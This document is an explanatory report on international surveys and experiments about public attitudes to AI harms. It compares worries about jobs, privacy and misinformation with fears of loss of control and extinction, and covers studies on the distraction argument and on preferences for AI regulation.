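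AI could also widen the gap between countries. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 51% of Americans said AI would increase the gap between rich and poor countries, 7% said it would reduce it, 16% expected little difference and a quarter weren't sure. Americans with a university degree were more likely to expect a wider gap than those without one (62% vs. 46%), and Democrats were more likely to expect it than Republicans (60% vs. 45%). But many of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, so Americans' answers are a poor guide to opinion in the countries that might fall behind.

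In the 47-country study, 76% of respondents were concerned that unequal access to AI would put some people at a disadvantage, and 40% said they had experienced or observed this.

### Privacy, false information, fraud and human contact

That study is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by researchers at the University of Melbourne working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, including at least 1,001 in each country. They asked how concerned people were about each of 13 possible harms, and whether they had personally experienced or observed it.

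| Harm, 47 countries | Concerned | Experienced or observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity risks | 85% | 44% |
| Loss of human interaction and connection | 83% | 55% |
| False or misleading information | 82% | 52% |
| Loss of skills and dependence on AI | 82% | 48% |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82% | 41% |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81% | 40% |
| Job loss | 80% | 42% |
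| System failure | 79% | 46% |
| Undermining of human rights | 79% | 34% |
| Inaccurate results | 77% | 54% |
| Disadvantage from unequal access | 76% | 40% |
| Environmental impact | 69% | 34% |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68% | 31% |

The top seven harms are within five points of each other, so most of this order means little. The figures are also high partly because the researchers offered five answers, from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", and counted the middle one, "to a moderate extent", as concerned. The ISSP survey counted its middle answer as neutral. This alone could explain much of the difference between the 80% who were concerned about job loss in this survey and the 60% who were worried about it in the ISSP survey.

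The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of four subjects: AI in general, AI that generates text and images, AI in healthcare, or AI that helps employers choose staff. Someone assigned to healthcare was asked about the harms of medical AI, so they probably had less reason to think of deepfakes. The percentages in the table are averages over all four subjects.

The item on loss of human interaction includes losing the option to speak to a person at a company's service desk, so it covers annoyance with automated customer service as well as loneliness. Privacy shares an item with intellectual property, so an artist worried about AI copying her pictures would count towards the same 82% as someone worried about her medical records. Fraud has no item of its own. People who fear scams may have chosen cybersecurity, where the examples given were hacking and malware, or manipulation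 and harmful use.

People most often reported experience of harms that are easy to notice, such as a chatbot replacing a clerk, a wrong answer or a false story online. They reported bias least often. Bias may be rarer, or it may be harder to notice, since an applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system will seldom learn why. The column also includes harms that people saw happen to others, so the 42% for job loss is not the share who lost their own jobs. That figure was higher in emerging economies (46%) than in advanced ones (34%), as classified by the International Monetary Fund.

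In Ipsos data from the Stanford HAI report, 48% of people across 30 countries trusted companies that use AI to keep personal data safe in 2025, about the same as in 2024. In the United States, 71% of respondents told Pew that AI would make personal data less secure, according to The Next Web (2026).

In the 47-country study, 64% of respondents worried that AI-generated content and automated accounts were manipulating elections (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*). YouGov later asked people in its nine Western countries what effect AI had had so far on 17 areas of life. In every country, more people saw a negative than a positive effect on the news media, and the same was true of national democracy.

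### Which harms lead and which vary most

In almost all of the 47 countries, either cybersecurity or loss of human contact worried the most people, and in every country either bias or environmental impact worried the fewest. Overall concern was nearly the same in advanced economies (79%) and emerging ones (78%), although individual countries ranged from 67% in China to 87% in Greece.

The exceptions at the top were China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, where job loss came first or equal first. China, Egypt, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia also have the four lowest levels of worry about cybersecurity in the study, so job loss may lead there mainly because worry about cybersecurity is so low, rather than because people are unusually afraid for their jobs. South Africa, by contrast, is in the top third for worry about cybersecurity, and worry about job loss is at least as high there.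 The Nigerian result also needs caution because, as Stanford HAI notes, the respondents were more urban and better educated than the population.

Jobs are probably the harm on which countries differ most. The ISSP found a gap of 39 points between Finland and the Philippines. Among YouGov's 17 areas, countries disagreed most about job security. The net score, which is the share of people who saw a positive effect minus the share who saw a negative one, was −56 in Britain but +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. The effect on creative culture came next, with net scores from −25 in Britain to +30 in Spain.

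Spaniards were the most positive about AI in general and Britons among the least positive, so some of the disagreement about jobs must reflect their overall outlook. But the gap between the highest and lowest of the nine countries' scores was only 29 points on healthcare and 35 on everyday tasks, compared with 66 on job security. If general attitudes to AI account for gaps of 29 to 35 points, they explain only about half of the gap on job security.

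## Surveys that set catastrophe beside everyday harms

The 47-country study covered 13 harms but not loss of control or human extinction, so it can't show whether people fear those two more than losing their jobs. To find out, pollsters have to put both kinds of harm on one list or ask about both in the same way. In surveys that do this, extinction ranks near the bottom, while loss of control sometimes ranks near the top. But when pollsters ask about extinction by itself, most people in the Western countries surveyed call it a real risk.

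### Common fears in 15 countries

Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. Eight have advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other seven are Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about what AI would do to society, and Nigerians were the most positive.

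Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that the most common fears included job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors. Misuse can be an everyday harm, such as emptying a bank account, or a catastrophic one, such as starting an epidemic. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", which suggests that some of them answered in their own words and that the fear didn't come only from a pollster's list. Some may have imagined machines overpowering humanity, and others software making every decision at the bank and the job centre.

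Zhang and Johnson name the three fears without ranking them, and they describe all 15 countries together. An overall result like this can hide large differences between countries. If job loss came first in half of the countries and loss of control in the other half, both would be among the most common fears overall.

The American results differ from the overall ones. Americans' top concerns were false information, deepfakes and job loss, all everyday harms, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026). These harms topped the list even though Americans have become much more pessimistic about AI. In 2024, 39% of them told Public First that AI would make society better and 34% that it would make society worse. By 2026, only 31% expected it to make society better and 40% expected it to make society worse.

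### An American list of complaints about AI companies

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026 and showed them 16 negative statements about American AI companies. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the share who agreed with each.

| Statement about AI companies (shortened) | Agree |
| --- | --- |
| People have used their products to spread false information | 39% |
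| Their products threaten people's jobs | 38% |
| They dismiss legitimate concerns about AI risks | 33% |
| They collect and misuse personal data | 33% |
| They train AI on people's data without clear consent | 32% |
| They threaten creative industries | 32% |
| They are moving too fast | 31% |
| They put profit before the public good | 31% |
| People are forming unhealthy relationships with their products | 31% |
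| Their products serve, or will serve, mass surveillance | 30% |
| They have too much influence | 30% |
| They waste resources such as electricity and water | 29% |
| Untrustworthy people run them | 28% |
| They force their products on consumers | 23% |
| Their products threaten the broader economy | 20% |
| There is a real risk that their products will end human civilisation | 20% |

The statement about the end of civilisation ties for last place, with about half as much agreement as the statements about false information and jobs. The margin of error for this sample is about three points, so the order of the statements between 28% and 33% means little. But the gap between jobs and the end of civilisation is far too large to be due to chance.

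Respondents could agree with several of the 16 statements. The percentages add up to 480, so the average respondent agreed with about five. They would probably have agreed with more if they had considered each one separately and carefully. In June, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs, but only 38% agreed in Morning Consult's survey that AI products threaten people's jobs. Respondents seem to have picked the complaints that bothered them most, so the results are closer to a measure of their priorities than of how worried they were.

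Morning Consult, however, asked about American AI companies rather than AI in general. Someone who is very afraid of AI might still not agree with the last statement because she expects a disaster to come from an army, a terrorist group or a Chinese laboratory rather than an American company, or because she trusts the companies but thinks nobody can control the technology for long.

The statements also differ in how much a person has to believe in order to agree. A person can agree with the one about false information just by thinking that somebody has already used AI products to spread it, which is plainly true, while the one about civilisation requires thinking there is a "real risk" that the companies' products "will cause" its end. Americans were also reluctant to blame the companies for another very large harm, since only 20% said that AI products threaten the broader economy. The civilisation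 result may therefore reflect doubts about blaming particular firms for damage on that scale, as well as doubts about the danger itself.

### Human control and jobs

In the autumn of 2026, Americans rated a catastrophic harm and an everyday one about equally when pollsters asked about both in the same way. The AP-NORC Center asked how important various goals should be for the US government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most people also gave high importance to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

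Respondents rated each goal separately, so eight in ten is the largest share of Americans who could put either goal first. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but someone with that concern could still rate human control as extremely important.

"Human control" is also a broad phrase. It covers both keeping a powerful system from escaping its developers and having a doctor check a diagnosis or a judge decide on bail. Someone who wants only doctors and judges to keep these roles would count among the eight in ten without fearing a catastrophe.

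In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents, while 2% volunteered that neither would happen and 12% had no opinion. Both options mention harm "to humanity", which suggests a choice between two catastrophes. But Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, described the result as a fear of people using AI "to do harm to others", and some respondents may have understood the first option that way too. It would then include fraud and deepfakes, and the question would compare everyday harms with a catastrophe.

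Misuse also ranks high in Australia. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report on a February survey, lists jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as the top concerns, unchanged from the campaign's first survey six months earlier. In the February survey, 46% of Australians said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The campaign wants stricter rules for AI, so its choice of questions calls for some caution. The order of concerns still resembles the American one, with everyday harms first and misuse, which can be everyday or catastrophic, close behind.

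### Extinction as a question of its own

People give much more alarming answers when asked about extinction alone. In September 2026, Public First polled people in Canada, France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States for Politico. In each country, a majority saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The ranges below come from an Azerbaijani news report, Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* ("Most residents of six countries saw AI as a threat to humanity").

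| Six Western countries, September 2026 | Lowest country | Highest country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 55% | 65% |
| See a very low risk or none | 22% | 33% |
| Say AI has gone far enough and should slow down | 45% | 51% |
| Want more powerful models for the benefits they may bring | 31% | 40% |

Loupia (2026) reports in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* that 62.3% of respondents in France saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to do so. Germans and Spaniards are also among the less worried Western publics in other surveys. In the United States the figure was about two thirds, according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, with 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris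 in 2024 and 60% among those who had voted for Donald Trump. The gap between these two groups of voters is about as large as the gap between the most and least worried of the six countries.

These majorities depend on the people who answered "moderate". On average across the six countries, 12% considered the destruction of humanity almost inevitable and 25.8% saw a moderate risk. Without the moderate answers, the share who saw a serious risk would fall from between 55% and 65% to between 29% and 39% on average. "Moderate" is also vague, since one person may use it for a chance of one in a hundred and another for a chance of one in three.

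Many people who see a moderate risk of extinction seem not to hold that view strongly. About 65% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough that its development should be paused, so at least 17% saw the risk without supporting a pause. Some may think that a pause wouldn't work or that other countries would ignore it. Others' answers about extinction may have little to do with what they want from their government.

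When Quinnipiac asked about concern in September, it got an even higher figure, with 73% of Americans very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The phrase "could potentially" makes it easy to express concern, since someone who thinks the danger is remote may still worry about it.

Both polls came out in the same month as alarming news about AI. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, trace the revival of the debate to 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI systems could escape meaningful human control. Days later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down development. These warnings may have raised the figures, but they can't explain most of them, because 61% of Americans in a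 2023 poll already believed that AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023).

Question wording affects answers more than three years of news seem to have. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, groups questions with similar meanings. Average agreement is 54% in the group on concern about extinction from AI, but 28% in the group on how people perceive the risk. The two groups contain only eight questions in total, the first from one country and the second from two. That is too few to estimate the effect of wording precisely, but the difference between the groups fits the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the third or so who chose one of Politico's stronger answers.

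### AI among the world's other dangers

Surveys can also gauge how much people fear catastrophe by comparing AI with other threats. In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to choose from a list up to three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction. The averages come from a YouGov paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues.

| Likely cause of human extinction, nine countries | Average share choosing it |
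| --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | 61% |
| Global warming or climate change | 40% |
| A pandemic | 30% |
| The bees dying out | 14% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 13% |

YouGov reports that AI's share ranged from 9% to 16% and nuclear war's from 53% to 65%. English and colleagues went too far in concluding that people seem unlikely to consider AI a threat to their existence. YouGov asked for the likeliest causes and allowed no more than three choices, so a person who thinks AI might wipe out humanity could leave it out because she believes nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely to do so.

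Politico's poll covered six of the nine countries in YouGov's. In each of the six, at most 16% of YouGov's respondents chose AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2025, but at least 55% of Politico's saw a moderate or greater risk of it a year later. Opinion may have shifted in between, but a shift of 40 points or more is unlikely. YouGov itself got both kinds of answer in Britain. In a separate survey of 1,287 adults there, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 59% would have been concerned about that threat without choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction.

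An older British result shows that AI can rise on such a list without more people expecting extinction. In 2023, YouGov found that the share of Britons who chose AI as one of the top threats to human survival had risen by 10 points in a year. The share who thought an event causing human extinction was likely in their lifetime stayed at 9% to 11%. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) still ranked far ahead of AI. Even so, 64% wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than the year before.

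AI ranks much higher as a concern when pollsters ask about the world's problems in general rather than about extinction. In Public First's poll of 15 countries, just over a third of respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalries between great powers. But "the development of AI" covers everything from unemployment to extinction, so people who fear only for their jobs count towards that third.

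YouGov's and Public First's lists also don't compare catastrophic AI harms with everyday ones. YouGov's respondents compared extinction through AI with extinction through other causes, and Public First's compared AI as a whole with problems such as immigration. Even if we knew how someone ranked AI on both lists, we wouldn't know whether they would rather have their government prevent unemployment from AI or a loss of control over it.

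### Military use

Fear of military AI is hard to find in these results because pollsters often leave military uses off their lists. Neither Morning Consult's 16 statements nor the 13 harms in the 47-country study include weapons. Respondents who most fear a drone that chooses its own targets would have to pick another category, such as misuse or harmful use. In Quinnipiac's poll, they might well have chosen humans using AI to harm humanity, although using an autonomous weapon involves both a human decision and a machine's.

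The closest item in YouGov's 2025 survey was AI's effect so far on peace and security. In all nine countries, more people saw a negative effect than a positive one, including in Spain and Italy, where views were positive even about job security. Publics with very different attitudes to AI therefore share this worry. However, "peace and security" may have made people think of propaganda, cyberattacks or terrorism as well as weapons, and the question didn't cover what AI might do in a future war.

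Around the start of 2021, Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. About six in ten opposed their use and about two in ten supported it. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to opinion today. It also measured approval rather than worry, and people can oppose autonomous weapons on moral grounds but rarely think about them.

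### Whether catastrophe ranks low everywhere

The claim fits the results on extinction in surveys that make people choose. Extinction or the end of civilisation came last on Morning Consult's list, and AI ranked below the loss of bees on YouGov's. But both lists were biased towards a low ranking, because Morning Consult tied the danger to particular companies and YouGov compared it with nuclear war.

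The claim doesn't fit loss of control, which was among the most common fears in Public First's 15 countries. Keeping AI under human control mattered to as many Americans as protecting workers did. People may find it easier to imagine losing control of AI than dying out because of it. They have already seen software do things its makers didn't intend, and they saw more examples in the news in 2026. Loss of control is also a less extreme prediction. It is part of any scenario in which AI escapes human control and causes extinction, but many people who expect it may think humanity would survive.

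Pollsters usually have room for only one catastrophic item in a list, and their choice of item can determine the result. Few people will pick extinction, but many may pick "AI getting out of control", including some who have nothing catastrophic in mind. A deadly biological attack or a long power failure caused by an AI system would fall somewhere between the two in scale. Morning Consult's list includes neither, so its low figure for the end of civilisation is weak evidence of how people would rank a disaster that killed a million people.

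"Everywhere" is the weakest part of the claim, because most surveys that report separate figures for everyday harms and for loss of control or extinction come from the United States. Public First's poll covered seven emerging economies, but its overall result doesn't show whether Nigerians or Indonesians rank loss of control above or below the threat to jobs.

### Whether catastrophe is a Western worry

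The idea that people outside the West worry less about catastrophe rests mainly on the surveys of overall mood, which found the most worry in the West. Public First also found a widespread belief in India and Singapore that AI would be good for society. Dreksler and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They add that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about certain risks. The same could be true of countries, with a public that is hopeful about AI still taking its dangers very seriously.

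In July and August 2025, GlobeScan, a research consultancy, surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories. It asked them to rate a series of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", on a four-point scale from "very serious" to "not at all serious". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the share of generation Z, people born from about the late 1990s on, who rated AI's dangers "very serious". The table groups these results by region and adds the median for each.

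| Region | Generation Z calling the dangers of AI "very serious" (%) | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe, North America and Australia | United States 40, Australia 34, Poland 31, United Kingdom 30, Canada 27, Germany 24, Portugal 20, Spain 20, France 18, Sweden 18, Netherlands 16, Italy 13 | 22 |
| Latin America | Mexico 33, Argentina 30, Colombia 29, Peru 28, Brazil 23 | 29 |
| Africa and the Middle East | South Africa 39, Kenya 34, Saudi Arabia 30, Nigeria 28, Türkiye 27, Egypt 25, Morocco 20 | 28 |
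| Asia | India 40, Indonesia 39, Singapore 30, South Korea 21, Vietnam 19, Hong Kong 19, China 13, Thailand 12, Japan 12 | 19 |

Young people in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East were more likely than young Westerners to call the dangers very serious. The median share was 28% across the 21 places outside the West and 22% across the 12 Western countries. Within the West, the share was at least 27% in all four English-speaking countries, but 20% or less in six of the eight countries in continental Europe. In Asia, India tied with the United States for the highest share, while Japan and Thailand had the lowest.

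A country's overall mood about AI doesn't predict these answers. Across 17 of the countries that both organisations surveyed in 2025, Pew's share of mainly concerned adults has almost no correlation (about 0.03) with GlobeScan's share of young people who see very serious dangers. In Pew's survey, for example, 19% of Indians and 50% of Italians were more concerned than excited, while in GlobeScan's, 40% of young Indians and 13% of young Italians called the dangers very serious. Part of the difference must come from the people each organisation asked, since Pew interviewed adults of all ages and older people tend to be more concerned. In India, Pew interviewed face to face and many people gave no answer, while GlobeScan's online survey missed everyone without internet access. Pew also asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while GlobeScan asked only about the dangers.

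Small differences in the table mean little. GlobeScan surveyed an average of about 970 people of all ages in each place. If a quarter of them belonged to generation Z, each figure would be based on about 240 people, and a result of 30% would have a margin of error of almost six points. The difference between the Western and non-Western medians is about that size, although it draws on many countries. The 27-point gap between India and China is far larger.

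That gap is a reason not to group China and India together, as people often do when they contrast a hopeful Asia with a fearful West. China's low figure is consistent with the 47-country study, also an online survey, in which Chinese respondents were the least concerned. India's high figure shows that a strong sense of danger can coexist with optimism about AI's effect on society, which Public First found there.

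These results don't show whether Indians fear loss of control, or whether Chinese people don't. "The dangers of artificial intelligence" may mean lost jobs to a graduate in Delhi and an uncontrollable machine to a student in Chicago. GlobeScan links the results to young people's worries about work. Politico's pollsters did ask specifically about the destruction of humanity, but only in six Western countries, which together have less than half India's population. Their majorities of 55% to 65% therefore can't be compared with opinion elsewhere. GlobeScan's results do rule out the claim that only Westerners see serious danger in AI. To test whether only Westerners fear catastrophe, a pollster would have to ask Politico's question in countries such as China, Nigeria and India.

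## Experiments on how people weigh harms and rules

Surveys record what people think, but they can't show what would change their minds. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan, about six military uses of AI. Weapons that kill without human control had the least support in every country. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of military AI overall. The survey is consistent with two explanations. Fear of AI may make people want their own army to have it, or people who see threats everywhere may both worry about AI and want a strong army. If the second explanation is right, making people more afraid of AI wouldn't change their views on the army.

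Random assignment can separate the effect of a text from the effects of readers' age, politics and temperament. Researchers randomly choose some participants to read the text, then ask everyone the same questions. Because those traits are spread roughly evenly across the groups, a difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the text.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard University about human extinction through AI. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs. The talk probably persuaded some newcomers.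 But without a comparison group, the study can't rule out that some people gave a higher figure to please the speakers. The audience also chose to attend, so we can infer little from it about people who didn't.

### The distraction argument

Experiments have been most useful in a dispute over whether talk of catastrophe distracts from everyday harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes this demand.

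Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument into steps. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- politicians write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

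The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who disputes it has to reject one of them.

If people can only worry about so much, those who hear that AI could cause human extinction should worry less about AI bias or job losses. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning who hears about extinction.

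### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, conducted between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by gender and political leaning.

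Each participant saw one of three sets of five headlines with short opening texts, or no headlines. One set was about existential risks, one about immediate harms and one about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across sets. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

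The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, which would produce some false positives by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
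| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
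| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A change of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stay put. The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but didn't make them take immediate harms less seriously. Six of the seven changes for immediate harms are upward, although only one of the six is significant.

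The only sign of distraction is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. The drop didn't recur in the third experiment, where the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

Participants rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact. Extinction would be far worse than any number of unfair loan decisions, so the similar impact ratings may reflect the limits of the scale. Someone who gives job losses a 9 can give extinction at most a 10. Still, the results suggest that people rank catastrophe lower mainly because they doubt it will happen.

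These experiments are good evidence against the simple version of the distraction argument, at least for Americans and Britons. But participants rated each harm separately, and distraction would show up more readily if they had to rank the harms or divide a budget between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings but based their conclusion on the ratings. They also measured the effect of five headlines, while the critics have years of news coverage in mind.

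### Distraction in institutions

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that the experiments are evidence against the idea that worrying about catastrophic AI risks distracts individuals from everyday harms. But they point out that the results leave open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends months on extinction risk has less time for deepfakes.

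Swoboda and colleagues also reject the argument for institutions. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment in AI and the growing fear of it. Executives were also prominent in debates on tobacco and energy, but they usually played down the risks. A company that emphasized the risk of extinction to avoid regulation would be taking a strange gamble, because frightened voters and lawmakers tend to want more regulation. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

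The last example is now out of date, because California passed a law on catastrophic risk the following year, but the state has now legislated on both kinds of harm. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data addresses a present harm but may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so they are not all neutral in this dispute.

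Interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. This is the best evidence offered by those who doubt that such talk distracts from present harms. It counts against a collapse of attention to those harms, but they might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction. Researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to hear nothing about extinction, so the question will probably stay open.

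Scholars concerned with poorer countries make another version of this argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) objects that wealthy parties who prioritize existential risk overlook people who are already suffering, and it mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya. It doesn't dismiss existential risk altogether. Experiments on American and British readers can't resolve this objection because it is about whose harms reach the agenda.

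### Messages that move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests three reasons why messages about existential risk did worst: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives.

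This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since a headline can persuade people that AI might cause a catastrophe without making them want to join a campaign. But Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, and they recommend emphasizing everyday harms to win support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. If other campaigners follow that advice, everyday harms will dominate public debate partly because people who fear extinction have chosen to talk about them.

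Making a distant risk feel personal may not be enough either. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two American experiments on cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites. Some participants wrote a story with an AI system about how the event would affect their own lives, while others read a story by an expert. Writing made both risks feel closer than reading did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). Policy views shifted by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding. Neither topic is a danger from AI, so these results are only weak evidence of how people would respond to the risk of extinction from AI.

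### Choosing between two sets of rules

A choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, measures what people prioritize when they can't have everything. Researchers create pairs of proposals with randomly chosen features and ask people to pick one from each pair. From many choices, they can calculate how much each feature raises a proposal's chance of being chosen.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals for AI rules, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a short text on the benefits and risks in each area. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation,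 whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

The next table works through Lundgren and Tallberg's example pair, using the combined results for all seven countries, in percentage points.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 43.74 | 43.74 |
| Purpose | Safety: +12.51 | Innovation: 0 |
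| Who develops the rules | Government: 0 | Technology firms: −2.86 |
| Level | National: 0 | International: +2.92 |
| Predicted share of contests won | 56.25 | 43.80 |

The starting value is the predicted share for a national, government-made proposal to promote innovation. Being international raises Proposal 2's share about as much as leaving the rules to firms lowers it, so nearly all of its deficit comes from its purpose.

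These shares are averages over all possible rivals, many of which also promise safety. When two proposals have the same purpose, safety can't decide between them, so the average share in such pairs is 50%. That was the case in three of every seven pairs. If *s* is the share of contests that safety wins against innovation, then

3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × *s* ≈ 56.3%, so *s* ≈ 61%.

People chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time. This doesn't mean that 61% of people prefer safety, because the result would be the same if 22% always chose safety and everyone else chose at random between the two.

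Some of the choices look careless. Participants chose the proposal on the left 55.8% of the time, giving it an 11.6-point advantage over the one on the right, almost as large as the effect of safety. Random assignment keeps this habit from distorting the other results, because every feature appeared equally often on each side. About 39% of participants also failed a demanding attention check, and those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

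### Differences between the seven countries

| Effect on a proposal's chance of winning (percentage points) | Safety instead of innovation | Firms instead of government | International instead of national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
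| India | +3.0 | −1.6 | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 | −10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that the preference for safety holds across countries is too strong for China and India, the world's two most populous countries. With the survey weights used in the main results, the effects in both countries fall just short of significance. Without the weights, both effects are significant, but the preference is still weakest there.

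Although the effect was weak in China, people there agreed more strongly than anyone else that AI requires regulation, with an average of 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.77 in India. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth from technology. Chinese participants may also have decided mainly by who would make the rules, since that mattered far more to them than safety did. National income doesn't explain the whole pattern, because South Africa's result is much closer to that of the United States than to India's.

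Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by firms, but they may still want limits on what firms do. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, surveyed people in six countries, including Brazil and South Africa, and found that they don't want companies to develop AI without government restrictions.

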